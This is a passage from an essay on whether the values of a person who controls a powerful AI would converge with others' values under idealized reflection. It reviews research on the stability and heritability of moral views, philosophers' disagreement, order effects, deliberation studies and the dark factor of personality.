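Yudkowsky used the same numbers in a note he added to Arbital's page on CEV in 2023. The note discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to combine many people's values through a kind of parliament. Delegates negotiate over what the AI should do, and if the talks fail, one is chosen at random to be dictator. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that this gives enormous power to anyone who really wants to hurt others.

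Suppose that 1% of the delegates would create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Failed talks are then worth −0.01 to the other 99%. The harmful delegates can offer to hurt nobody in exchange for all the resources in the universe. The others should accept, because that deal is worth 0 to them, which is better than −0.01. If the harmful delegates were only 0.5% of the parliament, failed talks would be worth about +0.5 to the others, who could then hold out for at least half of what they wanted.

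Arbital's page describes one advantage of giving weight to strong preferences. Animal rights activists wouldn't have to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because hardly anyone else would gain much from hurting animals, and a small group that cared a great deal could prevent it. This becomes a problem when a small group cares a great deal about causing harm and the rules give it a way to threaten people. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

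The parliament could remove the threat by having the AI do nothing when talks fail. The harmful delegates could still refuse to cooperate, but they couldn't offer to spare people from a hell that they had no chance of creating. Choosing a single controller at random doesn't allow for this remedy, because there are no talks and the lottery that made the parliament vulnerable decides the outcome directly.

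## How stable and heritable moral differences are

How much it matters who becomes the controller depends partly on how stable ordinary moral differences are. If people's values changed easily, a controller's present values would be a poor guide to the ones he would hold after reflection. Psychologists have studied the stability of moral differences by questioning the same people again after several years, and their heritability by comparing twins.

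### Whether people keep their place

Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their position relative to others on a trait over time. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, r, between people's scores on two dates. If the scores follow a bell curve, you can turn r into something easier to picture. Pick two people at random. The chance that whoever scored higher the first time also scores higher the second time is

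1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Much of the research on values uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten: universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for those close to you), tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Schwartz thinks that everyone recognizes all ten and that people differ in how they rank them.

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 Italians in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. The correlations between one survey and the next averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second. So if one person cared more about power than another, the chance that this was still true four years later was about 74% over the first interval and 78% over the second. Teenagers' values change more: *Stability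 and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (2026) reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.56 over three years. Among adults, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, found that the priorities of 3,962 New Zealanders were highly stable over three years.

Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, found a lower average correlation, 0.55 over two years, among 2,875 Australians who repeatedly chose the most and least important of five values. But stability depended heavily on how much a person cared about the value. For power over resources, the correlation was 0.92 around the 80th percentile of importance and only 0.25 around the 20th. People who care a lot about wealth seem to keep caring about it, while those who care little are less predictable. Benevolence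 was an exception, with correlations of about 0.5 at both levels of importance.

More than 60% of the Australians who answered the first survey had dropped out by the third. Those who stayed had put less value on power and more on being caring and dependable than those who left. The sample therefore underrepresents the kind of people we might worry about having in control.

Personality is steadier than values on average. Lake and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.75 for traits such as compassion and assertiveness in largely the same people. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 longitudinal studies and estimated that the correlation between measurements about seven years apart rises from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 after 50. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn and colleagues,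 2022), which combined newer data on 178,503 people, also found that stability rises through early life, but found little further increase after 25.

People can keep their rank while everyone changes. If each person in a group became kinder by the same amount, the correlation (r) between their earlier and later kindness would be exactly 1. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (*Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, 2023) followed 1,209 German peace activists for 18 years and used a representative German panel covering 26 years. Average values shifted until about age 40. People came to care more about others and about order and tradition, and less about status and success.

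A controller might not mellow with time, even if other people do. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, which reports on a 12-year Dutch panel, repeats Schwartz's list of likely reasons why adults' values change: upheavals such as war, the physical decline of ageing, and events such as becoming a parent or retiring. A controller whose AI kept him young, safe and in office would miss many of these experiences.

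### Whether people keep their moral judgments

A person could keep ranking benevolence highly and still change his mind about what it requires. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2017) studied moral judgments directly. Utilitarians are more willing than most people to sacrifice one person to save several. The researchers questioned 122 adults on two occasions. They also had groups of 130 and 327 people make 32 judgments each, across eight contexts that make people in general more or less utilitarian. How utilitarian people were compared with one another stayed largely the same, both over time and across contexts.

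In *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), however, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and a co-author seem to have found that the moral judgments they observed were unstable. They discuss why, and say that measurement error may be part of the explanation.

Both findings can be right, because single answers are noisy and averages are much less so. Suppose any two of a person's answers correlate at only 0.2. The average of n answers then correlates with the average of another n answers at

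0.2n / (1 + 0.2(n − 1))

which is 0.89 when n is 32. Someone can waver over each dilemma and still be reliably more utilitarian than his neighbour. An AI trying to learn its controller's moral outlook would do better to look at hundreds of his judgments than to rely on what he thought about one of them on a Tuesday.

*The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (Luttrell and Togans, 2020) starts from the finding that people's attitudes tend to withstand direct challenges when they see the issue as a moral one.

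### What twin studies measure

Heritability is the share of variation in a trait within a given population that is statistically associated with genetic differences. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, a greater likeness between identical twins should reflect their greater genetic likeness. With r_I for the correlation between identical twins and r_F for fraternal ones, the simplest estimates are

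heritability = 2(r_I − r_F)

shared environment = 2r_F − r_I

everything else = 1 − r_I

The last of these covers experiences that only one twin has, along with any errors in measurement.

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites German twin data. Right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for obedience, convention and collective security, correlated at 0.88 between identical twins and 0.60 between fraternal twins. This gives a heritability of 56%, with 32% for shared environment and 12% for everything else. Social dominance orientation, a preference for a ranking of groups with one's own favoured, correlated at 0.66 between identical twins and 0.62 between fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of only 8%.

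The simple formula underestimates heritability, though, because spouses tend to resemble each other in these attitudes (the twins' parents correlated at 0.45 and 0.42), which makes fraternal twins genetically more alike than the formula assumes. To allow for this, Kandler and colleagues included parents and other siblings in their new study, which covered 1,440 families. They found that genes accounted for similar shares of the variation in both attitudes. Parents also passed on authoritarianism partly through upbringing, but upbringing made no significant difference to social dominance. After they corrected for measurement error, experiences that family members did not share accounted for 37% of the variation in social dominance but only 14% of the variation in authoritarianism.

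In 2014, Peter Hatemi and colleagues combined data on more than 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies and found genetic influence on almost every measure of ideology they examined. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, which reviews twin studies of political outlook, includes heritability estimates for conservatism of 65% for men and 45% for women in a large Virginia study, and 56% in a Minnesota study of twins raised apart. It also describes a study in which genetic influence appeared only after age 20, perhaps because young adults leave home and choose friends and news that suit their dispositions. But Kandler and colleagues looked for the same pattern in authoritarianism and social dominance among twins of about 15, 21 and 27, and didn't find it.

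According to PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (2025), a twin study of utilitarian thinking by Timothy Bates estimated a heritability of 58% for impartial beneficence, which is equal concern for everyone's well-being, and 42% for willingness to harm some people for a greater good. The genetic influences on the two were largely separate. So someone can be willing to sacrifice others for a cause without caring much about people in general, which would be dangerous in a ruler.

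These percentages are ordinary for psychological traits. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, a Norwegian twin study, gives 30% to 60% as the typical range. Twin studies may also exaggerate heritability. In *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026) used US data on twins to split earnings into a part that depends on the worker and a part that depends on the firm. The heritability of the firm's part fell substantially when they left out twins who worked at the same firm. They conclude that twins' influence on each other can inflate heritability estimates for socially determined outcomes. Estimates for political and moral views could easily be inflated in the same way, since identical twins may talk to each other more than fraternal twins do.

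Methods that examine DNA directly usually give lower heritability estimates than twin studies. The essay *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* reports a heritability for height of 45% from DNA and 70% to 80% from twins. For behavioural problems, the figures are 6% and 58%. A twin estimate for something as hard to measure as a moral outlook can't be assumed accurate to within a few points.

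### Two studies of moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped to develop, holds that people's moral judgments grow out of intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. If these intuitions are part of a person's basic disposition, they should be fairly stable and at least partly heritable. Kevin Smith, John Alford and colleagues (2017) tested this on Australian twins in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* and found that moral foundations were neither very stable nor clearly heritable. However, Zakharin and Bates (2022), using two sets of twin data covering 2,020 people, estimated a heritability of 49% for the "individualising" concerns, care and fairness, and 66% for the "binding" ones, loyalty, authority and purity.

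The main reason for the difference is probably measurement. Kevin Smith and colleagues used a very short, improvised set of questions in their first survey, around 2008, and a better questionnaire about two years later. The reliability of a questionnaire is the share of variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to noise. Noise makes two surveys agree less than the people themselves do:

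observed r = true r × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose nobody's moral foundations changed between two surveys, but the scores had a reliability of 0.3 in the first and 0.7 in the second. The observed correlation between the two sets of scores would be only 0.46, and the foundations would look unstable.

Measurement noise also lowers estimates of heritability, because random errors affect each twin separately and so count as something the twins don't share. If a measure's reliability were 0.3, a trait with a true heritability of 50% would appear to be only 15% heritable, which might be indistinguishable from zero in a modest sample.

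Zakharin and Bates reduced this problem by modeling what several foundations have in common. If someone scores high on loyalty, authority and purity alike, random error is unlikely to be the reason. The model estimates the heritability of this common part, so its figures should be higher than those for separate scores. The 66% applies to a broad concern for the group and is less informative about loyalty or purity alone. Three of the five foundations showed no significant genetic influence of their own, though Zakharin and Bates say their shortened questionnaires may have been too weak to detect it.

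Zakharin and Bates therefore have the better evidence on heritability, at least for the broad concerns, but they don't settle whether the foundations are stable. In *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, Kevin Smith and Hatemi later gave twins moral dilemmas instead and found that the responses were heritable. The theory also assumes that the foundations come before politics, but this is less clear. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) found in *Ideology Justifies Morality* that people's political beliefs predict their moral foundations. People may identify with a political side first and then learn the moral concerns that go with it.

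In *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (2026), older people in Britain and the United States on average put more weight on the binding concerns than younger people did, and slightly less on equality. Because the study compared people of different ages at one time, it can't separate the effects of aging from those of generation.

### From present differences to idealized values

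Rank-order stability doesn't measure how far apart people are, so it can't show whether these differences would survive reflection. If reflection moved everyone 90% of the way towards the same target, most of their differences would disappear, but everyone would keep the same rank and r would be 1. The correlation would also be 1 if reflection left the differences as large as before.

Heritability has a similar limitation because it is a ratio. In the simplest model,

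heritability = genetic variation / (genetic variation + environmental variation)

Suppose the genetic and environmental variation in some moral attitude each equal 4, so that its heritability is 50%. An AI then gives everyone the same excellent information, which reduces the environmental variation to 1. Heritability rises to 80%, although the total variation has fallen from 8 to 5. People would disagree less, but a larger share of their remaining disagreement would be genetic.

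People may also keep a value for decades because they have never had to think about it. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of experiments, describes an account of values as truisms, in which people accept values such as honesty or loyalty without having many reasons ready because hardly anyone around them disagrees. Such a value could give way quickly when someone asks a good question about it, though it could also turn out to have excellent reasons behind it.

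Whether a disposition came from genes also matters little for idealization. A man may be as ashamed of his inherited jealous temper as Fred was of his hatred, while his sister regards the religion she learned entirely from her parents as the best thing about her. There is more reason for extrapolation to remove the temper than the religion, even though the temper is the heritable one. To predict what either sibling would keep, we would have to ask what they think of their own dispositions. Questionnaires on values and personality mostly measure what people care about and what they are like, not whether they would choose to stay that way.

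The evidence does support some narrower conclusions, including that people start reflecting from different moral views. These differences aren't just moods or noise, so an AI that extrapolated two controllers' values from their present minds would start with different views for each. Their extrapolated values would agree only if reflection made them converge.

Time alone is unlikely to do this. Habryka thought that over centuries a ruler would have to make an effort to stay the same, and Roberts and DelVecchio's finding that correlations fall as the interval grows gives this some support. If a correlation of 0.75 over seven years kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 0.06 after seventy. (It would probably level off, because some of what makes people different doesn't change.) A ruler who now cares far more about power than most people do would then probably end up closer to the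 average. But a falling correlation only means that people's positions relative to one another change. They could be as spread out at the end as they were at the start, and the ruler could have drifted from one extreme to another.

Temperament gives a stronger reason to expect people's idealized values to differ, because it can affect which arguments a person finds convincing. Smillie, Katic and Laham link curiosity to judging acts by their consequences and politeness to judging them by rules in *Personality and moral judgment*. Lake and colleagues cite evidence that personality traits predict people's later values better than values predict later traits. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study of English police trainees which suggests that training strengthens the values it promotes mainly in people who already hold them.

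The two Elenas drifted apart because they read the same books in a different order. An inherited difference in sympathy could drive two people apart even if they read everything in the same order. Rereading in a different order would not help them, because their temperaments would still differ.

A good AI could at least show a callous controller that more sympathetic people find certain arguments much stronger than he does, and that his genes strongly influence his own reaction. He might then trust that reaction less. But he could reply that genes influence the sympathetic people's reactions just as much, and that their feelings stop them from thinking clearly. Knowing where both temperaments came from wouldn't settle which one he should reason with.

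## Whether reflection and argument reduce moral disagreement

A callous controller and a sympathetic one could argue for centuries about whose feelings were distorting their judgment. Nobody has run an experiment that long or observed ideal reflection. The closest evidence comes from people who argue about ethics for a living and ordinary people who have spent a weekend or a few weeks on a moral question. If argument tends to reduce moral disagreement, these groups should show some sign of convergence.

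### How professional philosophers divide

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited. One question was about moral theory, and respondents could choose more than one answer. Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Virtue ethics was chosen by 37% of respondents, deontology by 32% and consequentialism by 31%, while 18% gave some other answer.

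Two philosophers picked at random from those who chose exactly one of these theories would have chosen the same one about 34% of the time, compared with 33% if the three theories were equally popular.

Philosophers agree much more about some other questions. The table leaves out people who didn't choose a side.

| Question | How those who chose a side divided | Chance that two of them agree | Chance if they had split evenly |
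|---|---|---|---|
| Which moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics 38%, consequentialism 32%, deontology 30% | 34% | 33% |
| What makes a life go well? | A list of goods 63%, satisfied desires 22%, pleasant experience 15% | 47% | 33% |
| Would you push a man off a bridge to save five others? | No 72%, yes 28% | 60% | 50% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 81%, yes 19% | 69% | 50% |
| Would you divert a trolley from five people towards one? | Yes 83%, no 17% | 71% | 50% |
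| Would you enter an experience machine? | No 85%, yes 15% | 75% | 50% |
| Is abortion permissible? | Yes 86%, no 14% | 76% | 50% |

Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track before they split. Most familiar moral questions lie on the shared stretch, so his comparison would lead us to expect agreement on them. Someone who controlled a very capable AI would soon face questions on which the theories disagree.

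*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) gives an example of disagreement from population ethics. Totalists want the largest possible sum of well-being. Critical-level theorists think an extra life improves the world only if it is better than some threshold. If creating enormous numbers of barely happy beings produces the largest sum, the critical-level theorist's ideal world might be worth about 1% of what was possible by totalist standards, and the totalist's ideal world might be worse than nothing by critical-level standards. Philosophers who have spent their lives on such questions haven't agreed on the answers. The essay's illustration of humanity after ideal reflection still has three camps, with invented shares of 50%, 30% and 20%.

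Settling a few big disputes by argument probably wouldn't settle philosophers' other disagreements. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers and looked for the answers that best predicted all the others. Belief in God came first and moral realism second, but even the best ten together explained only about 12% of the variation.

### Eleven years of further thought

Bourget and Chalmers had asked many of the same questions in 2009, and some people answered both times. Among them, the share who chose only consequentialism fell from 29% to 24%, the share who chose only deontology fell from 23% to 21%, and the share for virtue ethics rose from 16% to 19%. The chance that two people who had each chosen a single theory would agree went from 35% to 34%, so eleven more years of thinking did not increase agreement.

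Their views on the trolley problem moved away from the majority view. The share who would divert the trolley fell from 75% to 67%, while the share who wouldn't rose from 6% to 11%. Some of these changes may have occurred because the 2020 form made it easier to give a mixed answer.

Most of the changes were small, and Bourget and Chalmers take this as some confirmation that philosophers don't often change their minds. But these are net changes. If ten deontologists became consequentialists and ten consequentialists became deontologists, the survey would show no change. The figures are therefore better evidence that the group didn't converge than that its members kept their views.

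### Whether temperament predicts a philosopher's views

If callous and sympathetic philosophers ended up with different theories after decades of argument, that would suggest that starting points survive much reflection. Yaden and Anderson, in *The psychology of philosophy* (2021), asked 314 professional philosophers the 2009 questions and gave them short tests of personality and other traits. After correcting for the large number of comparisons, they found no link between any view and narcissism or any of the five standard personality traits, which include agreeableness.

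Philosophers' ethical views did correlate with their interests and experiences. Those who were more interested in numerical information were more likely to be consequentialists (a correlation of 0.22) and less likely to be virtue ethicists (−0.25). Skill with numbers made no clear difference. Those who had had a profound religious experience were more likely to be virtue ethicists (0.22) and less likely to be consequentialists (−0.21).

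These tendencies are weak. By the formula for rank-order stability, a correlation of 0.22 means that the more numerically minded of two philosophers will also be the more consequentialist about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The direction of influence is also unclear, because consequentialism may make people more interested in numbers.

The lack of a link with personality is weak evidence too. With 314 people and such a strict correction, a correlation had to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant. The personality test also had only two questions per trait, and the noise from such a short test hides real differences.

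Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, looked more closely at a single personality trait. They gave German participants a personality test, a story about a world in which everything has a cause, and a ten-question quiz on the philosophy of free will. Compatibilists believe that people can be free and responsible for what they do even if earlier causes determined it. A controller's view on this could affect how he treats his enemies, since he may want them to suffer because he thinks they deserve it.

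People who did better on the quiz were less inclined to compatibilism, and knowledge accounted for about 9% of the variation in judgments. Warmth, one part of extraversion, accounted for about another 5%, with warmer people more inclined to compatibilism. The effect of warmth was about as strong in experts as in novices, so learning about the subject had changed people's views without removing the influence of their temperament.

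Feltz and Cokely (2019), in *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions*, combined 25 studies with 2,811 participants and found an average effect of extraversion of 0.19, on a scale close to that of a correlation. The effect was 0.22 when the story contained something upsetting, such as a murder, but only 0.09 when the question was abstract, and that smaller effect could have been zero. Yaden and Anderson may have found no effect of personality on views about free will because they asked the question in the abstract, where the effect is probably too small for their study to detect.

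An AI could ask its controller moral questions both in general terms and through vivid cases. But as with Igor's sense of honour, someone would have to decide whether a vivid case had distorted the controller's judgment.

The traits researchers have measured explain only a little of the disagreement among philosophers. The rest might come from deeper differences in what philosophers care about, or from accidents such as who taught them and what they read first.

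### The same cases in a different order

Psychologists can test whether the order in which people read moral cases affects their judgments. In the Switch case, you can divert a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, you can save the five only by shoving a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Most people approve of Switch and disapprove of Push. But people who read Push first often condemn it and then condemn Switch too, apparently to be consistent. Those who read Switch first approve of it but still condemn Push.

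Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers about as much as other people. Order also seemed to affect whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect of pursuing it. This principle would explain why Push is worse than Switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), a blog post about the results, Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers who read Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first.

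When a second pair of cases was ordered to push people the same way, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among philosophy PhDs who worked on ethics, they were 62% and 29%. By then, everyone had read all the same cases, so like the two Elenas, they had reached different conclusions from the same information.

The effect on principles may not be reliable, however. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger study with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. Philosophers accepted the doctrine at about the same rate whether they read Switch first (59%) or second (62%). The design had changed in several ways, so the earlier result could still hold under the original conditions, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

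The order of the cases did still affect how participants judged them. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated Switch at 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The effect was not clearly smaller for philosophers than for other academics, or for philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases than for those who didn't. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second.

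Asking people to reflect didn't shrink the order effect either. Half the participants had to wait before answering, and the instructions encouraged them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long to answer, 98 seconds instead of 49 for the first case, but a minute and a half is still very little time to reflect. The result surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who are still inclined to think that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the most famous papers on the trolley problem, would give the same answers in either order.

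*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says that later studies have confirmed these effects. The 2020 survey also found an effect of question order. Among philosophers who refused to push the man, 33% of those who saw the pushing question first also refused to divert the trolley, compared with 16% of those who saw it second.

But Bourget and Chalmers also checked every pair of questions for order effects, making 9,900 comparisons. Only two passed a threshold that about one would pass by chance. One was the pair of trolley cases, and the other was a pair of questions with no obvious connection. Strong order effects may therefore be unusual, and researchers may have studied the trolley cases so much partly because the effect is so clear there.

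The order in which cases are presented might still influence a whole discipline over decades. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka discusses a version of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that the one person's body stops the trolley. Many philosophers think it is permissible to turn the trolley in this case. Otsuka wonders whether they think so only because Thomson introduced it alongside the ordinary trolley problem. When he showed his students a case like Push and then a looping case closer to it, most of those who voted said that killing the one was wrong in both. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had looked quickly at published papers and found no strong link between the order in which authors presented the cases and the views they reached.

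Another commenter suggested telling philosophers about order effects and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought this might reduce the effect, or might make it worse by making people more anxious to be consistent. He added that even if their answers settled, the result might have nothing to do with the moral truth. To predict a controller's idealized values, it would be enough to know that the answers settled in the same place whatever the order.

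### Whether philosophers are a fair test

You could object that philosophers aren't typical reflective people. People who enjoy disagreement are more likely to go into philosophy, and philosophers build their careers by finding faults in others' work, since journals have little reason to publish an article that only agrees with an earlier one.

Selection clearly happens among philosophers. In the 2020 survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The specialists might have been persuaded by arguments that other philosophers haven't studied, but many probably chose the subject because they already believed. *Philosophical Temperament* (Livengood, Sytsma et al., 2010) compared more than 4,000 philosophers and non-philosophers and found that philosophers were more reflective than people with the same amount of education. The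 study couldn't determine whether philosophy makes people reflective or attracts reflective people.

Philosophers are also selected in ways that should, in some respects, make agreement easier. They like arguments, are good at them and are used to giving up claims they can't defend. They are also much more alike than people in general. About three quarters of those who answered the survey were men, and 80% belonged to the analytic tradition, which dominates philosophy in English-speaking countries. If people this similar still can't agree on a moral theory after decades of argument, it isn't obvious why a Russian autocrat and a Bolivian farmer would.

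The reward for disagreeing can't explain all the disagreement among philosophers. A philosopher could become famous by showing that the external world doesn't exist, but 80% of those surveyed think that it does and that we can know about it. Most also answered anonymously, so nobody would reward them for an original answer, though their careers could still have shaped what they sincerely believe.

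Differences in how carefully philosophers think don't seem to explain their moral disagreements. *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, a study of reflective thinking and philosophical views, found a few links between the two that held up after allowing for education and other factors, but the ones it singles out are not about moral theory. For example, less reflective people were more likely to believe in God, and more reflective people were more likely to think that science reveals the fundamental nature of the world.

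I think these objections weaken the evidence from philosophers but don't reverse it. Philosophers are human and have limited time, so their failure to agree doesn't show that ideal reflection would fail too. But someone who expects ideal reflection to produce agreement has to explain why a lifetime of ordinary reflection produces so little.

### When ordinary people deliberate

Deliberative polls avoid some of these problems. The organizers invite a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them talk in small groups and question experts. In 2019, America in One Room did this with more than 500 registered voters over a long weekend. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues reported in 2021 that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many policies and came to dislike each other less. A comparison group that only answered the questions did not change in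 the same way.

It is encouraging when discussion leads people to agree on a policy, but they may still disagree about what the policy is for. Suppose that after a weekend of discussion, two voters both come to support admitting more refugees. One thinks that her country has a duty to help them, and the other has learned that refugees pay more in tax than he had assumed. The discussion changed his view of the facts but not his terminal values. If he became all-powerful, he wouldn't need the tax revenue and would have no reason to let the refugees in.

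List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) found that deliberation brought people's preferences closer to being "single-peaked", especially on issues that had previously attracted little attention. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed along one line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. For example, if a town is choosing between a low, medium and high budget for its schools, someone who likes the high budget best would normally put the medium one second. If she puts the low one second, she may be thinking about something other than the amount of money. After deliberating, people agreed more about what the disagreement was about, but they did not generally agree more about which option was best.

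Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview 500 Americans to identify their values. It asked each participant how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as one from a girl considering an abortion, and what they thought was important to pay attention to. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one of these values to another would have become wiser. The researchers combined the judgments into a "moral graph", which ranks values higher if participants considered them wiser. About 89% of participants felt the process had represented them well, and about the same share thought the result was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked highest.

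That is a remarkable level of satisfaction on such a divisive subject, but the question was how to advise somebody who will make her own decision. People who disagree completely about abortion can still agree that a good adviser should help the girl think clearly and find someone she trusts. People might find it much harder to agree on which values are wiser for a controller, who decides for everyone else.

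Better reasoning could also drive people apart if they use it to defend their side. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 Americans a table of numbers that was easy to misread. Some saw numbers on whether a skin cream worked, and others saw numbers on whether a gun ban reduced crime. People who were good with numbers interpreted the skin cream table more accurately. They interpreted the gun ban table more accurately mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives were further apart than the least numerate ones.

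An earlier study's famous finding that skill in reasoning makes people more partisan may not hold generally. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. Neither study suggests that skill alone would make people agree.

### What an ethics class changes

Eating meat is a useful test case because the arguments are familiar, the facts are fairly easy to learn and people can act on their conclusions. In the 2020 survey, 48% of philosophers thought eating meat was permissible in ordinary circumstances and 45% thought it wasn't. Among specialists in normative ethics, 49% thought it wasn't, so further study of ethics is associated with only slightly more opposition. Bourget and Chalmers mention an earlier study that found a larger gap, though, with 60% of ethicists and 45% of other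 philosophers rating meat eating as bad.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether studying ethics in class changes students' opinions and behavior. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article and discussed it for 50 minutes, and some students also watched a video. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. Receipts from campus restaurants showed that the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others.

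So a single class can change what people believe and even what they eat for lunch. But it made the students less likely to agree with one another, because it persuaded some and not others. Two students from the charity group would give the same answer about factory-farmed meat 59% of the time (0.29² + 0.71²), and two from the meat group only 51% of the time (0.43² + 0.57²). Agreement would rise again if later classes persuaded most of the rest, and stay the same if they persuaded nobody else, but one class can't show which would happen.

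Many studies of persuasion report how far the average person's views moved, but the question about idealized values is whether people's views end up closer together.

### What a better test would measure

A better experiment would recruit people who wanted very different things, including some who cared little about others, and follow them for months or years. Everyone would study the same facts and arguments, but in different orders. The researchers would ask about ends with the facts held fixed, for example by describing exactly how a policy would affect everyone and then asking whether people wanted it. An AI tutor could make such a study affordable, but the researchers would have to check that it wasn't overwriting people's views. One way to check would be to give some participants a tutor with the opposite leanings.

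They could then describe where each person ended up with an equation:

end = a + b × start + c × order + noise

Here b is the share of people's original differences that survives, and c is the effect of the order in which they studied. If b and c were both close to 0, people would be converging regardless of where they started or the order in which they studied. If b were close to 1, they would be about as far apart as when they began.

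Measurement error could easily make moral disagreement seem to shrink when it hasn't. Suppose b is really 1, so that the differences between people don't shrink at all, but the first questionnaire has a reliability of 0.6. The estimate of b will be about 0.6, and 40% of the original disagreement will seem to have disappeared. To avoid this, the researchers would have to question people several times before the study began and compare the spread of their views at the start and at the end.

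They would also have to report more than the average. Suppose b were 0.1 for 99 people in every 100, and 1 for the remaining person, who started out enjoying other people's pain. The average would be about 0.11, which looks like strong evidence of convergence, but it would not reassure anyone if that person became the controller.

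## Whether dark personality traits would survive reflection

Some people begin with little concern for others, and a few enjoy hurting them. Psychologists worry most about the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. The University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* describes psychopathy as a lack of empathy and self-control, together with impulsive behavior. Narcissism is excessive self-absorption and a sense of superiority, and Machiavellianism is a callous, manipulative attitude that the end justifies the means. Many researchers also study sadism, a desire to hurt others for one's own pleasure or benefit.

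People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, much as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. *The dark core of personality* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2018) proposed that the traits share a common core, called the dark factor of personality, or D. Someone high in D pursues their own ends while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", and has beliefs that seem to justify this. The ends can be money, status or a feeling of superiority.

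*Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) used answers from more than 165,000 people to develop questionnaires for D. Most were volunteers who had found the researchers' website through news coverage, so the sample wasn't representative. But the scores did predict behavior. For example, people with high scores made more selfish and more sadistic choices in experimental tasks.

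People can have the same D score for different reasons. According to Moshagen and colleagues, one might hardly notice the harm he does, another might notice it and not care, and a third might enjoy it. As controllers, they could end up with very different idealized values. An AI that pointed out the harm might change the first person's plans, but the second would find the information irrelevant, and the third might want to hear more because he enjoys the harm.

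### How stable the dark factor is

A 2021 study by Ingo Zettler and colleagues followed more than 1,200 adults for four years. ScienceAlert reports that D was more stable over that time than any single dark trait. This may be partly statistical, because a score based on many different questions contains less noise, as does an average of many moral judgments. But D also predicted people's separate dark traits four years later, often about as well as their earlier scores on those same traits did.

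Dark traits still change. Average levels of Machiavellianism and psychopathy seem to fall between people's early twenties and mid-forties, although narcissism stays about the same. ScienceAlert also describes a 2025 paper that found higher average D in countries and US states with worse social conditions. Bad conditions may make people more callous, but the causation could also be reversed.

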